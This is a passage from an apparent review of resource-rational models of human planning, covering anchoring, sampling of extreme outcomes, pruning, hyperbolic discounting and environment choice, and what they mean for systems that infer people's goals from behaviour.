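The example also shows how goals and costs can be confused. If the stakes are halved, so that the choice is worth $5(1 - 0.5^d)$, and the cost stays at 1, the best depth is again two. An observer who sees her look two steps ahead cannot tell whether she finds thinking hard or doesn't much care when she gets home. From her depth, the observer can infer only the ratio between the stakes and the cost, and only roughly, since with the original stakes any cost between 1.25 and 2.5 would lead to the same depth.

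### Thinking as a series of decisions

People don't usually fix a depth in advance and search every route to that depth. Someone planning a drive may drop a route as soon as they remember a toll, or stop looking once one road seems clearly better than the rest. A *meta-level decision process* represents this by treating thinking itself as a series of decisions about what to compute next:

- The state is what the planner has worked out so far, such as the parts of a map it has already considered.
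- The actions are computations, such as estimating the value of one more place, plus the option to stop thinking and act.
- Each computation changes the state by revealing something the planner did not know.
- Each computation costs a fixed amount, $\lambda$. On stopping, the planner receives the expected value of the best plan it has found.

The best policy for this process specifies what to think about as well as when to stop. Testing it on people is hard because their actions reveal little about their thoughts. One small planning task has only eight routes, but a person could consider the places along them in more than 2.7 billion different orders.

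In 2022, a group of psychologists made planning observable by having people click to reveal the information they could plan with. Participants moved a cartoon spider three steps through a web. Each location in the web held a gain or loss of 5 or 10 points, hidden until the participant clicked on it, and every click brought a three-second wait. Participants could stop clicking and move at any time. The researchers could therefore see which locations each person considered, in what order, and when they stopped.

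In the first experiment, the 95 participants earned on average 0.92 points per round less than the best possible score for the number of clicks they made, and 4.94 points more than random clicking would have earned. They mostly explored whichever path looked most promising so far, which is close to the best strategy in that web. However, a simple rule of this kind fit almost as many participants (41) as the full optimal model did (45), so this experiment alone could not show that people weigh costs and benefits in any general way.

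The second experiment tested this by changing where the large gains and losses were. When they were at the start of each path, the best strategy was to check the first point of every path. When they were at the end, it was best to follow one path all the way before trying another. Participants changed their order of search to match. In the third experiment, participants could click anywhere, and those who faced large values at the ends tended to look there first. The fourth replaced the web with a road trip on which participants looked up hotel prices by typing city names. In seven of the eight environments across the four experiments, the optimal model predicted people's clicks better than flexible combinations of simple rules did.

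These results support the idea that people use mental effort well, at least in small problems. However, the participants had practised with immediate feedback, and the screen kept a record of everything they had found, so they did not have to remember it. Even the first web had more than four billion possible states of knowledge, and the researchers had to calculate the best policy over all of them. A city's road network has far more, so Armstrong and Mindermann's complaint that the proposal is extremely difficult still applies to anything as large as ordinary life.

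### Measuring limits and costs

In the clicking experiments, the researchers knew the length of the wait but not how much each participant minded it. They estimated the cost per click from the same kind of behaviour the model was meant to explain. Russek, Acosta‐Kane and colleagues (2025), in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, note that most earlier work assumed the cost of thinking and did not measure it. They studied online chess, where thinking uses up time on a visible clock and a player who runs out loses.

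Their data cover more than 12 million games. To estimate how much thinking would help in a position, they had the chess program Stockfish choose a move after a very shallow search and again after a deep one, and compared the quality of the two moves. Players spent longer on positions where the deep search helped more. This relationship was closer among stronger players, and when the measure used only information available to the player at the time. A simple model based on the measured value of clock time reproduced the broad pattern. This is better evidence than a fitted penalty on thinking can give, but it measures the value of time on a chess clock. The driver has no such clock, and mental effort may be unpleasant even without time pressure.

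Planning depth can be measured more directly. In *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving*, Eluchans, Lancia and colleagues (2025) gave people 90 puzzles on a phone. Each puzzle gave the player 60 seconds to trace a path through several gems on a grid without visiting any point twice. Some puzzles could be solved by always heading for the nearest gem. In others this led to a dead end, and the player had to plan up to eight gems ahead. Eluchans and colleagues compared each person's path, up to the first time they turned back, with the paths of eight artificial planners that differed only in depth. For every group of puzzles, people's paths best matched those of the shallowest planner that could solve the puzzles.

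People therefore do not seem to have one fixed planning depth that a modeller could measure once and use everywhere. This fits the cost-benefit account, because a plan one gem too short may be worth almost nothing in these puzzles, unlike in the smooth example above. But it raises the question of how people recognise the depth a puzzle needs before solving it. The analysis covers only the 65 of the 160 recruits who attempted at least 80 puzzles, and they may have been unusually willing to think.

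Other limits concern what a mind can do at one time. Lewis and colleagues describe an experiment in which people name the pitch of a tone aloud and press a button in response to a visual pattern, earning more for speed but losing points if the button press comes first. Two theories of the mind's architecture differ on whether it can select several responses at once or only one. Researchers can derive the best strategy under each theory and see which better matches people's reaction times. They can also measure how long each mental step takes a particular person and build those durations into the model of that person.

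Memory and belief can be limited too. In *Boundedly Rational Meta-Learning in Sequential Consumer Choice* (2026), a consumer carries lessons from one set of choices to another and represents uncertainty with a small number of random draws. Using fewer draws takes less computation but moves behaviour further from the ideal. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (Benthall and Lujan, 2026) makes forming memories part of the decision model. Standard models of choice under uncertainty assume that an agent draws the correct conclusions from everything it has seen, which would rule out a driver who has forgotten that the faster road exists.

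### When the limits are merely fitted

A modeller who may choose any limits can make any behaviour optimal. If the driver is modelled as a machine that can run only the program "river if clear, highway if raining", her policy is bounded-optimal whatever she wants. This is the indifferent planner again, with the fixed list now described as a limit. The modeller can get the same result by assigning no penalty to the observed policy and a very large one to every other policy. Requiring the planner to be optimal therefore rules out degenerate pairs only if the limits come from something other than the behaviour being explained.

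When a prediction fails, the normal method is to revise the assumed limits and test again. Howes, Lewis and Singh (2014) recommend this, so that optimality is "maintained (but not tested)". This is reasonable for studying the mind's limits but riskier for inferring goals, because a system that always explains a surprising choice by a new limit will never correct a mistake about what the person wanted. Griffiths and colleagues acknowledge that an earlier procedure of this type had no rule for when to stop revising, which would worry critics of such models. Lieder and Griffiths suggest stopping once the predictions are accurate enough or the model includes all the relevant limits in a sensible form, even if a substantial misfit remains.

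The researchers made a revision of this kind in the clicking experiments. When participants could click anywhere and large values were spread evenly, 92.4% of their clicks followed on from a point they had already revealed, compared with 75.5% for the optimal planner. The researchers therefore added a preference for searching forwards to all their models. They suggested that people carry this habit over from everyday life, where they often have to work forwards from the present to find out which places they can reach. In the road-trip task, the optimal model predicted people's behaviour best when the models included this preference, but a simpler rule did better when they didn't. Finding the same preference in a new task makes it more believable as a real limit, although the researchers estimated its strength again for that task.

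Lewis and colleagues propose two safeguards. The modeller should select the program by how well it serves the objective, never by how well it fits the data, although the data may help to estimate a few features of the machine. The modeller should also check that the explanation fails without the limit, since otherwise the behaviour is not evidence for the limit. They warn that even then, a different machine or set of environments might have explained the behaviour equally well.

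In all these experiments, participants were playing for points or trying to win at chess, so the researchers could take the goal as given and use behaviour to study the limits. A system watching the driver doesn't know her goal. It could first estimate her limits from puzzles with known rewards, then use them to interpret her commute. But the puzzles would show how many points she would give up to avoid thinking harder, while her commute depends on how she weighs that effort against getting home early or seeing the river. To convert one into the other, the system would already need to know something about how much she values points compared with those things.

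## Deriving known human biases from the cost of thinking

A modeller who can choose any limits on a planner's thinking can make any mistake optimal. Deriving a human bias from such limits is therefore useful for a planner prior only if the derivation also predicts results that were not used to build it. Some derivations do this, but others only fit existing data with parameters chosen for that purpose.

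### Anchoring as an early stop

In 1974 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of people and asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below the number where it stopped. People then estimated the percentage, and those who had seen a high number gave higher estimates. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people take the number as a first guess, or anchor, and stop adjusting it too soon.

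Stopping soon may be sensible if adjusting takes time. Lieder (2017), in *The anchoring bias reflects rational use of cognitive resources*, models the process with an algorithm that statisticians use to draw samples from complicated distributions:

1. Start at the anchor.
2. Consider a small random change to the current estimate.
3. Accept the change if the new value is more plausible, given what the person knows. If it is less plausible, accept it with a probability equal to the ratio of the two plausibilities, so a value half as plausible has a one in two chance.
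4. Repeat for a set number of steps, then report the current estimate.

After enough steps, the starting point no longer affects the estimate on average. Statisticians throw away the algorithm's early values, which they call burn-in. In *Burn-in, bias, and the rationality of anchoring*, Lieder, Griffiths and Goodman had earlier compared anchoring to stopping before burn-in is over.

Each step shrinks the expected error by a roughly constant factor $r$. If the anchor is a distance $D$ from the right answer, each unit of error costs $c_e$ and each step costs $c_t$, then taking $t$ steps has an expected total cost of

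$$c_e D r^t + c_t t$$

Suppose anchors are on average 40 units from the right answer, each step removes 20% of the remaining error, and the penalty is 1 per unit of error and 2 per step.

| Steps | Remaining error | Cost of the steps | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.0 | 0 | 40.0 |
| 4 | 16.4 | 8 | 24.4 |
| 6 | 10.5 | 12 | 22.5 |
| 7 | 8.4 | 14 | **22.4** |
| 8 | 6.7 | 16 | 22.7 |
| 12 | 2.7 | 24 | 26.7 |

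Seven steps are best, because the seventh removes 2.1 units of error and costs 2, while the eighth would remove only 1.7. The person therefore stops 8.4 units short of the correct answer, on the side of the anchor. If each step costs 4, four steps are best and 16.4 units of error remain. If each step still costs 2 but error costs twice as much, ten steps are best and 4.3 units remain.

If the anchor is 80 units away and the person takes the usual seven steps, the remaining error doubles to 16.8. Someone who could tell that this anchor was unusually far off would take ten steps and finish 8.6 units away, about as close as before. A bias that grows in proportion to the distance therefore suggests that people set their effort for typical problems and don't adapt it to each one.

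The model does not explain why anyone would start an estimate from a number on a wheel. Lieder answers that people who mention a figure in ordinary conversation usually have a reason, so it makes sense to treat the figure as a clue. This may be true, but it is an assumption about the situations people are used to and doesn't follow from the cost of thinking.

### Fitting the older experiments

In his doctoral thesis, *Beyond bounded rationality*, Lieder (2018) compared the model with a range of published anchoring results. He asked a separate group of people what they believed about each quantity and how sure they were. He then fitted the size and relative cost of a step to each experiment.

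In a 1995 experiment, people's estimates retained about 48% of the difference between a low anchor and a high one, and the model gave 53%. Matching the average is weak evidence for the model, because it has two adjustable numbers. But the model also predicted fairly well which of the 15 questions would show more anchoring (a correlation of 0.62), and that pattern depends on beliefs Lieder had measured separately.

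The fitted numbers vary widely. They imply 29 steps in the 1995 experiment and 8 in a set of studies where people came up with their own anchors. In another study, they imply that payment for accuracy raised the number of steps from 5 to 1,000. The model predicted that this payment would reduce anchoring by 42%, but the actual reduction was 8%. Lieder points out that many small steps can produce the same adjustment as a few large ones, so the data don't determine either number well. That is a fair defence of the model as psychology, but a planner prior requires a value for the cost of thinking before any behaviour is observed, and these fits don't supply one that carries over between tasks.

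Two of the comparisons are more convincing because Lieder reused model settings from other experiments. In a 1989 study, business students added 400 to the last three digits of their phone number, then estimated the year in which Attila the Hun was defeated (AD 451). With settings from the 1995 experiment, the model correctly predicted that their estimates would rise linearly with this anchor, though it overshot for the highest anchors.

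The other comparison concerns the effect of paying people to be accurate. Payment reduced anchoring when people had thought of the anchor themselves, as when someone estimates the boiling point of water on Mount Everest by starting from 100°C, but not when the experimenter supplied the anchor. Some researchers concluded that the two kinds of anchoring have different causes. Lieder fitted the model to the results for people's own anchors, where payment increased the number of adjustment steps from five to nine, and applied the same increase to supplied anchors. The model predicted almost no change there: adjustments covered about 44% of the distance with or without payment. This is because people know less about the quantities in those questions. When the values on both sides of an estimate seem about equally plausible, a step in the wrong direction is almost as likely to be accepted as one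 in the right direction, so extra steps make little difference.

### Charging for time and for errors

Lieder, Griffiths and Huys (2018) tested the model on new data in *Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment*. Participants saw a bus timetable and ten days of actual departures, then predicted when a commuter who had reached the stop at a given time would get on a bus. They could earn up to 100 points per prediction. Depending on the round, they lost 30 points for every second they took, 10 points for every unit of error, both, or neither. In the first experiment, participants had to find their own starting point. In the second, they first answered whether the commuter would leave before or after a suggested time.

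The model predicts that people will adjust furthest when only errors cost points and least when only time does. The results, from 24 participants in the first experiment and 43 in the second, give the share of the distance between the starting point and the correct answer that people covered on average:

| | No charge | Errors only | Time only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own starting point | 43.6% | 57.8% | 19.6% | 42.5% |
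| Suggested time | 30.0% | 44.4% | 24.5% | 32.0% |

Both rows have the predicted order. The percentages are less informative than the order, because buses are partly unpredictable, so even a perfect forecaster would have covered less than the full distance. That unpredictability can't easily explain the differences between conditions, since the buses were no less predictable when people lost points for taking time.

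Still, many theories predict that people will try harder when effort is rewarded. Lieder's thesis therefore compares several models of the first experiment, including one in which people stop as soon as their estimate seems plausible enough. A model that chooses the number of steps by weighing the two costs best described about 64% of participants. It needed an extra fitted number for how much people dislike being wrong even when errors carry no penalty. The experiment also tested only two levels of each cost, so, as Lieder and colleagues note, it cannot show whether people adjust their effort gradually or switch between a fast mode and a slow one.

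The second experiment gives weaker support to the idea that people start from the number they hear. The suggested time was three minutes after either the first or the second scheduled bus, and the buses in the example timetable ran 20 minutes apart. If participants had started from these times, the analysis should have recovered starting points about 20 minutes apart, but it estimated them at 9.7 and 12.7 minutes. The suggestion clearly had some effect, but other things must also have shaped the starting point.

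The experiments help with Armstrong's chocolate buyer, who may be anchoring on a number or may enjoy naming a price close to it. Charging for errors would weaken the number's influence in either case, because it would make matching the number more expensive. Charging for time should strengthen anchoring but have no effect on a taste for matching. In the first bus experiment, charging for time cut the average adjustment from 51% to 31%. A system that accounts for the cost of thinking therefore has some reason to treat this kind of influence as a mistake. It still needs a normative assumption, because a further taste for matching numbers in a hurry could also explain the result.

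### Imagining the outcomes that matter most

People overestimate how often extreme events happen and give them too much weight in decisions, for example by refusing to fly or playing the lottery. Lieder, Griffiths and Ming Hsu explain this as a good strategy for someone who can imagine only a few outcomes. If they picture outcomes in proportion to how often they occur, they will probably miss a rare disaster. They can do better by picturing the important outcomes more often and then correcting for the extra attention.

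This is *utility-weighted sampling*. If outcome $o$ has probability $p(o)$ and value $u(o)$, and $\bar u$ is the average value of the option, the person imagines $o$ with probability

$$q(o) \propto p(o)\,\big|u(o) - \bar u\big|$$

They then estimate the option's value as an average of the outcomes they imagined, weighted by $p(o)/q(o)$, so an outcome that comes to mind ten times too often counts for a tenth as much.

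Suppose the highway gets the driver home 5 minutes sooner on 99 evenings out of 100, and on the other evening a jam gets her home 95 minutes later. On average, the highway saves 4 minutes. An ordinary evening is 1 minute away from that average and a jam is 99 minutes away, so the formula gives them equal shares ($0.99 \times 1 = 0.01 \times 99$). There will be a jam in half of the evenings she imagines.

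If she imagines two evenings and only one has a jam, the weights correct her estimate to exactly 4 minutes. If neither has a jam, she expects to save 5 minutes and still takes the highway. But a quarter of the time both have jams, and she stays on the river road because weighting can't help without an ordinary evening to compare them with. If she had imagined jams as often as they occur, she would have made this mistake only 2% of the time.

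Utility-weighted sampling helps when the rare event is bad enough to change the right choice. Suppose the event is a crash, as bad for her as losing 995 minutes. The highway is now worse on average by 5 minutes. If she imagines two evenings sampled at their natural frequency, 98% of the time neither includes the crash, and she takes the highway. With utility-weighted sampling, she makes this mistake only a quarter of the time. The method makes her much safer here, though it made her too cautious in the first case. A system that doesn't know how she thinks might conclude from that caution that she hates traffic jams far more than she does.

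The derivation has two weak points. First, the formula contains $\bar u$, the quantity the person is trying to estimate, so a real mind would have to use a rough guess. Second, the standard proof that this way of sampling gives the most accurate estimate assumes many samples, but the bias appears because people take few.

Lieder compared the theory with people's judgements of how often events happen, with their choices between gambles they had read about or learned from experience, and with contestants' decisions on the television show *Deal or No Deal*. The theory reproduces a pattern in which people take risks for unlikely gains and avoid them for unlikely losses, and do the reverse when the gain or loss is likely. Psychologists already had a formula that describes this pattern, so matching it is not strong evidence. The judgements of frequency are a better test, because if important outcomes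 come to mind more often, they should also seem more common, even to someone who has no decision to make. Lieder found this bias. The same assumption therefore explains errors in memory and in choice that psychologists had studied separately.

### Plans that begin with a loss

Anchoring and the overweighting of extremes are mistakes in single judgements and choices. Researchers have done less work on mistakes in planning sequences of actions. One of the clearest comes from experiments published in 2012, in which Quentin Huys and other researchers asked people to plan several moves ahead, where each move won or lost points. People tended to stop evaluating a plan as soon as it reached a large loss, even if a larger gain lay just beyond it. The researchers called this *pruning*, because it cuts a branch off the tree of possible plans.

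Limited computation gives a good reason to prune. With two options at each move, there are 256 ways to make eight moves. Rejecting every plan that starts with a particular large loss leaves 128, so one glance saves half the work. This is worthwhile if

$$128\,c > p\,g$$

where $c$ is the cost of evaluating one plan, $p$ is the probability that the best plan lies behind the loss, and $g$ is how much better that plan would be. The formula also predicts when people should stop pruning. If good plans often begin with a loss, $p$ rises and the rule should disappear.

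In the experiments, people kept pruning even when it was badly counterproductive, and those who reported more symptoms of low mood pruned more. An ordinary dislike of losses did not explain this. The researchers concluded that large losses trigger pruning as a reflex. In the clicking experiments, by contrast, people changed the order of their search when the large gains and losses moved. The cost of thinking therefore explains why a mind might have a pruning rule, but not why people apply it where it hurts them. One could reply that the rule was worth having in other settings, where a large early loss often meant injury and left no chance of recovery. The explanation would then depend on what those settings were like.

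A system that watches the driver could easily mistake a pruned plan for a preference. If she never takes a road that begins with a toll, she may hate paying tolls, or she may stop planning that route at the toll without considering what lies beyond it. Raising the value of what lies beyond the toll would help distinguish these explanations only if she prunes less when the stakes are higher, and the 2012 results suggest that she might not.

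### Objections from other researchers

The harshest of the commentaries published with Lieder and Griffiths's account of resource rationality is by Ernest Davis, a computer scientist, and Gary Marcus, a psychologist. They think anyone who is honest about their own decisions will remember a time when impatience had serious consequences they could have foreseen. Lieder and Griffiths argue that odd beliefs can survive when they make little difference to a person's life, because neither evolution nor learning would then have corrected them. Davis and Marcus reply that this cannot explain drunk driving, or the hundreds of people who have died taking selfies.

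They also think the theory does little to explain which tasks people find easy. People recognise hundreds of faces from school after decades, yet forget where they parked three hours ago. Parachutists have forgotten to pull their ripcords. Memory tricks can greatly increase how much an ordinary person remembers, which suggests that the usual limits do not come directly from the brain's hardware.

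Davis and Marcus also object to Lieder and Griffiths counting *confirmation bias* among the biases that rational models have explained. They point out that the cited studies define it as testing the outcomes that one's current theory predicts, which can be a good strategy for finding certain kinds of laws. The term usually covers much more. For example, someone who believes that the moon landings were faked notices and remembers whatever supports this belief and dismisses the rest. Deriving the testing strategy does not explain this behavior.

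In their reply to the commentaries, Lieder and Griffiths present resource-rational analysis as a method for modeling mental processes, explaining why they differ between people and change over time, and finding ways to improve them. They had already written that it is too early to know how resource-rational people are. The method is enough for psychology without that knowledge, but not for goal inference. A system that assumes a drunk driver thought about the risk as much as was worthwhile may infer that he places little value on staying alive.

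Several commentaries concern the limits themselves. Christopher Bates, Chris Sims and Robert Jacobs object that each explanation assumes a different limit: time for decisions, storage for memory, the number of variables for reasoning. They would derive all of these from a single limit, the amount of information a mind can carry. Cvetomir Dimov thinks many successful applications hardly depend on the mind's actual capacities. Those capacities are hard to measure because every experiment involves several mental processes at once, so he recommends building one model of the whole mind and refining it across many tasks. Lieder and Griffiths accept that measurement is a problem, and say that modellers who have to fit a limit should judge the model by whether it predicts phenomena it was not designed to explain. By that standard, the carried-over predictions about Attila and about payment are stronger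 evidence than the closer fits.

Children's mistakes offer another way to test whether biases come from limited mental resources. Vikranth Bejjanki and Richard Aslin note that children under about 8 to 12 often fail to combine what they see with what they have learned, which adults do nearly optimally. But six- and seven-year-olds did as well as adults in a simpler version of the task, so their mistakes in the harder version seem to come from having fewer mental resources rather than from lacking the method. Since these resources grow with age, researchers can estimate them at different ages and check whether the mistakes change as the theory predicts.

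The philosopher Matteo Colombo asks when a departure from resource rationality counts as a mistake. Lieder and Griffiths do not expect anyone to be perfectly resource-rational, because people also need shortcuts for choosing their shortcuts. Colombo argues that the theory cannot determine which behaviour is irrational without a rule for how close to resource-rational people must be. A goal-inference system needs such a rule to decide which actions to learn from and which to discount.

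The historians Henry Cowles and Jamie Kreiner show how easily an observer can misjudge people's goals. In early medieval Europe, wealthy Christians gave land to monasteries and paid for lights to burn in churches day and night. Some of their heirs saw this as waste, but the donors gained political standing from their generosity and believed they would get the wealth back in heaven. An observer who assumed the donors wanted to keep their estates intact would have looked for a limit on their thinking, when the error was in the assumed goal.

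### How much of the list this covers

Psychologists have reported dozens of biases, and Lieder and Griffiths cite derivations for more than a dozen, from overconfidence to hyperbolic discounting, though the evidence behind the derivations is uneven. One model of limited attention accounts for several of these biases, including people's neglect of base rates and their tendency to underestimate how different the future will be.

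| Behaviour | Proposed explanation | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing an option about as often as it pays off, instead of always choosing the better one | Imagining one outcome is enough when acting takes at most three times as long as imagining | Earlier studies in which people chose the better option more often as the stakes rose |
| Taking the first bet with a high enough payoff for the likeliest outcome | The best strategy for small stakes when one outcome is much likelier than the others | A new experiment, after a computer had derived the strategy |
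| Seeing a nearly vertical line as further from vertical than it is | The brain represents common angles more precisely than rare ones | A predicted link between this bias and how well people tell angles apart |
| Deciding which way a cloud of dots is moving | Stopping when more evidence is no longer worth the time | People wait longer than the best strategy would |

The second row is the best example of a prediction made in advance. Researchers gave a computer a description of the task and the cost of looking up each payoff, and it found a rule that no psychologist had described. A follow-up experiment showed that people use this rule when it is the best one. In the simple visual tasks in the last row, people think too much, contrary to the common view that they think too little.

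Other entries on the list have little to do with limited computation. The explanations given for the gambler's fallacy and some errors in logic are that laboratory tasks differ from the situations people are used to, or that participants wanted something other than what the experimenter intended. These explanations may be right, but using them requires a description of people's usual environment or of their goals, and the goals are what a goal-inference system is supposed to find.

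Lieder (2020) writes that his work refutes the view that anchoring and the overweighting of memorable events show that people are fundamentally irrational. The evidence partly supports him. Both biases can result from sensible ways of saving effort, and people save less effort when mistakes have worse consequences. But the evidence doesn't establish that people save the right amount. The broad form of confirmation bias, reckless choices with obvious dangers, and pruning that continues when it does harm still lack a good derivation from the effort that thinking takes.

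Even where the theory works well, it describes people's results better than their individual steps. In one set of planning tasks, people achieved about 86% of the best possible score for balancing good decisions against time spent, but their mental steps matched those of the best strategy only about 55% of the time. Different ways of planning can score almost equally well, so the cost of thinking does little to predict which one a person will use. Because a goal-inference system has to interpret particular choices, a planner prior built on this theory would need to allow for many nearly optimal planners.

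## Choosing the environments in which the planner counts as optimal

After setting the limits on a planner's thinking, a modeller has to choose the distribution of environments in which to evaluate the planner. This choice helps determine which planner is best, and therefore which human habits count as mistakes.

Consider how often the driver should compare the river road with the alternatives. Suppose a comparison costs her as much as one evening on the wrong road. On any evening there is also a probability $h$ that a different road becomes the fastest, and she won't notice until she next compares. If she compares every $n$ evenings, her average loss per evening is roughly

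$$\frac{1}{n} + \frac{hn}{2}$$

where 1 is the cost of an evening on the wrong road. The loss is smallest when $n = \sqrt{2/h}$. If the fastest road changes once in 10,000 evenings, she should compare every 141 evenings, and if it changes once in 100, every 14. A driver who compares every 141 evenings makes no mistake in the first case. In the second, she spends nearly half her evenings on the wrong road.

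Kryven, Curtis and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive maps are generative programs*, found that people's planning suits some environments better than others. They asked 30 people to find exits hidden in mazes made of repeated units. People tended to search one unit at a time, even when crossing between units would have made the search shorter. A model that plans once per unit and reuses the plan predicted this better than models that plan across the whole maze with limited foresight. They point out that most laboratory planning tasks lack the regular structure of streets and buildings, and that researchers usually attribute people's poor results on these tasks to short planning horizons. Reusing plans saves effort in a real town, even though it is a weakness in random mazes.

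### Rewards that may disappear

People who discount *hyperbolically* value a reward $V$ that is $t$ years away at $V/(1+kt)$, where $k$ measures impatience. Luhmann and Bixter (2014), in *Subjective Hazard Rates Rationalize “Irrational” Temporal Preferences*, give the example of someone who prefers $100 now to $200 in three years, but $200 in nine years to $100 in six. With $k = 1$, the $200 is worth only $50 in the first choice, while in the second it is worth $20 and the $100 is worth $14.30. After six years the second choice turns into the first, so this person may plan to wait for the $200 and then change their mind, which many researchers call irrational.

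Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, showed that the hyperbolic curve is correct in one kind of environment:

1. A reward runs a constant risk $\lambda$ per year of disappearing, so it survives to time $t$ with probability $e^{-\lambda t}$. Someone who knows $\lambda$ should discount exponentially and never has a reason to change their mind.
2. The person does not know $\lambda$ but thinks low risks likelier than high ones. Their prior is exponential with mean $k$, which gives each value of $\lambda$ the density $\frac{1}{k}e^{-\lambda/k}$.
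3. Averaging the probability of survival over all values of $\lambda$ gives

$$\int_0^\infty \frac{1}{k}\,e^{-\lambda/k}\,e^{-\lambda t}\,d\lambda = \frac{1}{1+kt}$$

The result is the hyperbolic curve, because a reward that has lasted six years is probably one of the safe ones, so waiting another three years adds little risk.

However, someone who updates their estimate of the risk as they wait never reverses a choice. After $s$ years without losing the reward, they should lower that estimate, and the mean of their prior falls from $k$ to $k/(1+ks)$. In the example, it falls from 1 to 1/7 after six years. The $200 is then worth $200/(1 + 3/7) = \$140$, which is still more than $100 in hand. The larger reward is worth 1.4 times as much as the smaller one, just as it was at the start.

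People do reverse their choices. *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting* (Dasgupta and Maskin, 2005) gives the example of choosing between seven hours of tax paperwork on April 1 and eight hours on April 15. In February most people would pick the earlier date, but as April approaches many would rather put it off. Dasgupta and Maskin write that Sozou's model predicts "just the opposite", because the person should become more determined to stick to the plan. By the formula above, the relative appeal of the two options instead stays the same, but neither result would produce a reversal.

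Sozou's curve could still produce reversals if people applied it afresh each day, as though someone had just promised the reward. They would then not have to track how long they had waited. But the reversals would come from a limit on updating, and the environment would explain only the shape of the curve.

Dasgupta and Maskin propose a different environment, in which the timing of rewards is uncertain. A blackbird can watch a raspberry bush or a blackberry bush, but not both. Suppose the raspberries are worth 10 and should ripen in 10 days, while the blackberries are worth 15 and should ripen in 20. Either crop has a 4% chance each day of ripening early, and crows arrive at a rate of 10% a day and eat everything. At the start, watching the blackberries is worth 5.6 and watching the raspberries 4.7. If neither crop has ripened early by day 10, the bird should switch to the raspberries, which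 are now ready and worth 10. Watching the blackberries is worth only 8.2 at that point, because part of its initial value came from the chance that they would ripen in the first ten days.

In this environment, an urge to switch serves the bird well, but it does harm in a laboratory where the delays are fixed. In experiments, pigeons chose between a small early meal and a larger late one, and could change their choice while they waited. Many that chose the larger meal later switched to the smaller. A third key removed the option of switching. Few birds used it at first, but many of those that had often switched eventually learned to press it and wait for the larger meal. One would expect this if the urge suited one environment and the birds had some ability to learn about another. But Dasgupta and Maskin did not measure how often wild birds, or people, make decisions with uncertain timing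 of this kind, and they say that a proper test would have to examine those decisions.

Someone who saves for Christmas and then spends the money on a summer holiday is always making a mistake in Sozou's environment, but in Dasgupta and Maskin's the change of mind is correct when the timing of rewards is uncertain in the usual way. A system that infers the goals of hyperbolic discounters therefore needs more than the discount curve to determine whether the plan or the spending reflects those goals. *The anatomy of choice* notes that fitting a discount parameter to someone's choices cannot reveal which beliefs about the environment produced them.

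Asking people about their beliefs may help. Luhmann and Bixter asked 43 students questions such as how likely a place on a course was to stay open for another week if it had already been open for twelve. The average answer rose from 0.48 after short periods to 0.53 after long ones. This small increase fits Sozou's account, but it also fits a risk that really does decline. An earlier study, *A hyperbolic decay of subjective probability of obtaining delayed rewards*, found that people's confidence in receiving a reward fell along a hyperbolic curve. Luhmann and Bixter warn that the study's instructions may have produced this curve, because they told participants to keep in mind how they had just valued the same rewards. Neither study explains the reversals.

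### Ancestral environments

If natural selection shaped human planning, the obvious choice is the distribution of environments that human ancestors faced. Fossils and ancient sediments contain evidence of climate, terrain and diet, but not of how often a forager had to choose between two promised rewards or how often such rewards failed to arrive. The relevant period is also hard to define. Farming is only about 10,000 years old, yet dairying has already led to the spread of genes that let adults digest milk, so selection continued after farming began.

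Simulations can show what a known feature of the landscape would have favoured. In *Spatial planning with long visual range benefits escape from visual predators*, Mugan and MacIver (2020) had a simulated prey animal cross a grid to safety while a predator hunted it. One version of the prey planned by simulating up to 5,000 future positions before each move. The other acted from habit, choosing a route that had worked before and following it to the end whatever the predator did. Mugan and MacIver varied the number of obstacles and used 20 random landscapes at each level.

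Planning beat habit only at middling levels of clutter, where open ground alternated with cover. In open landscapes and in very crowded ones, successful escapes all followed much the same path, so repeating an old route worked about as well as planning. In the patchy landscapes, the best move depended on where the predator was, and the prey could use obstacles to hide. These patchy landscapes resemble savannah. In satellite images of the Okavango Delta in Botswana, which researchers regard as similar to the habitats of early human ancestors, the pattern of gaps fell within the range that favoured planning.

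The simulation relies on many simplifications. The prey had a complete map and an accurate model of the predator. It could look about six moves ahead, though reaching safety took at least fourteen. The simulation also put no penalty on thinking, so it measured the benefit of planning but not whether that benefit is worth the effort. Even so, it shows that the value of planning depends heavily on the distribution of environments. Prey that act from habit survive almost as well as prey that plan on a simulated coral reef, but they often die on a simulated savannah.

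Knowing that human ancestors lived on something like savannah is not enough to explain why the driver acts from habit. Mugan and MacIver distinguish between escaping a moving predator and travelling through territory where the dangers and the food stay put. When they stay put, an animal plans at first and then turns its successful routes into habits. A commute resembles a trip to a familiar food source more than it resembles an escape. But a modeller who already knows that drivers act from habit can easily choose the comparison that predicts it.

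### Measured and generated environments

A modeller can instead study the environments people live in now, where data are available. To explain why people do well by betting on names they recognise, the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer counted how often companies appeared in major newspapers. Counting is practical for one kind of clue, but not for the full range of problems a person meets.

In *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning*, Jagadish, Thalmann and colleagues (2025) used the language model Claude 2 to produce the problems. They asked it to name pairs of related quantities, such as calorie intake and weight, and then to supply plausible values for each pair. This gave about 10,000 small prediction problems. Roughly 75% of the relationships were straight lines, and most of those sloped upwards. They compared the problems with 60 real datasets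 and then trained a neural network on them, so that it learned to predict well in a world with those statistics.

The network was trained without human answers, but it shared several human tendencies, such as learning rising lines more easily than falling ones. In one experiment, people looked at 24 scatter plots and drew the curve they thought lay behind each. The network's squared error in predicting these drawings was 0.017 when the points filled the plot and 0.022 when people had to extend the curve beyond them. A network trained on problems from an older, handmade distribution had errors of 0.026 and 0.042. In choices between two options, the network was the best model for an estimated 73% of people when each option had two features and 63% when it had four. For learning categories, it was hardly better than the closest competing model (43% against 41% in one experiment).

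This is good evidence that the statistics of ordinary problems explain some human tendencies, and it makes a broad environment distribution much easier to build. But the problems come from a model trained on human writing, so they may reflect people's expectations about the world as well as facts about it. If people overestimate how often things rise together, and their writing reflects this, the generated problems could share the error, which would make it look like a correct response to the environment. The comparison with real datasets reduces this worry but doesn't remove it, because researchers tend to collect data where they already expect a relationship.

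Jagadish and colleagues also acknowledge that their network largely ignores the cost of thinking and that researchers still have to decide which features of the environment matter. The experiments cover learning and single choices, not sequences of actions such as a driver's commute. Text written in recent centuries describes the modern world, so it suits a theory in which people learn their habits rather than inherit them.

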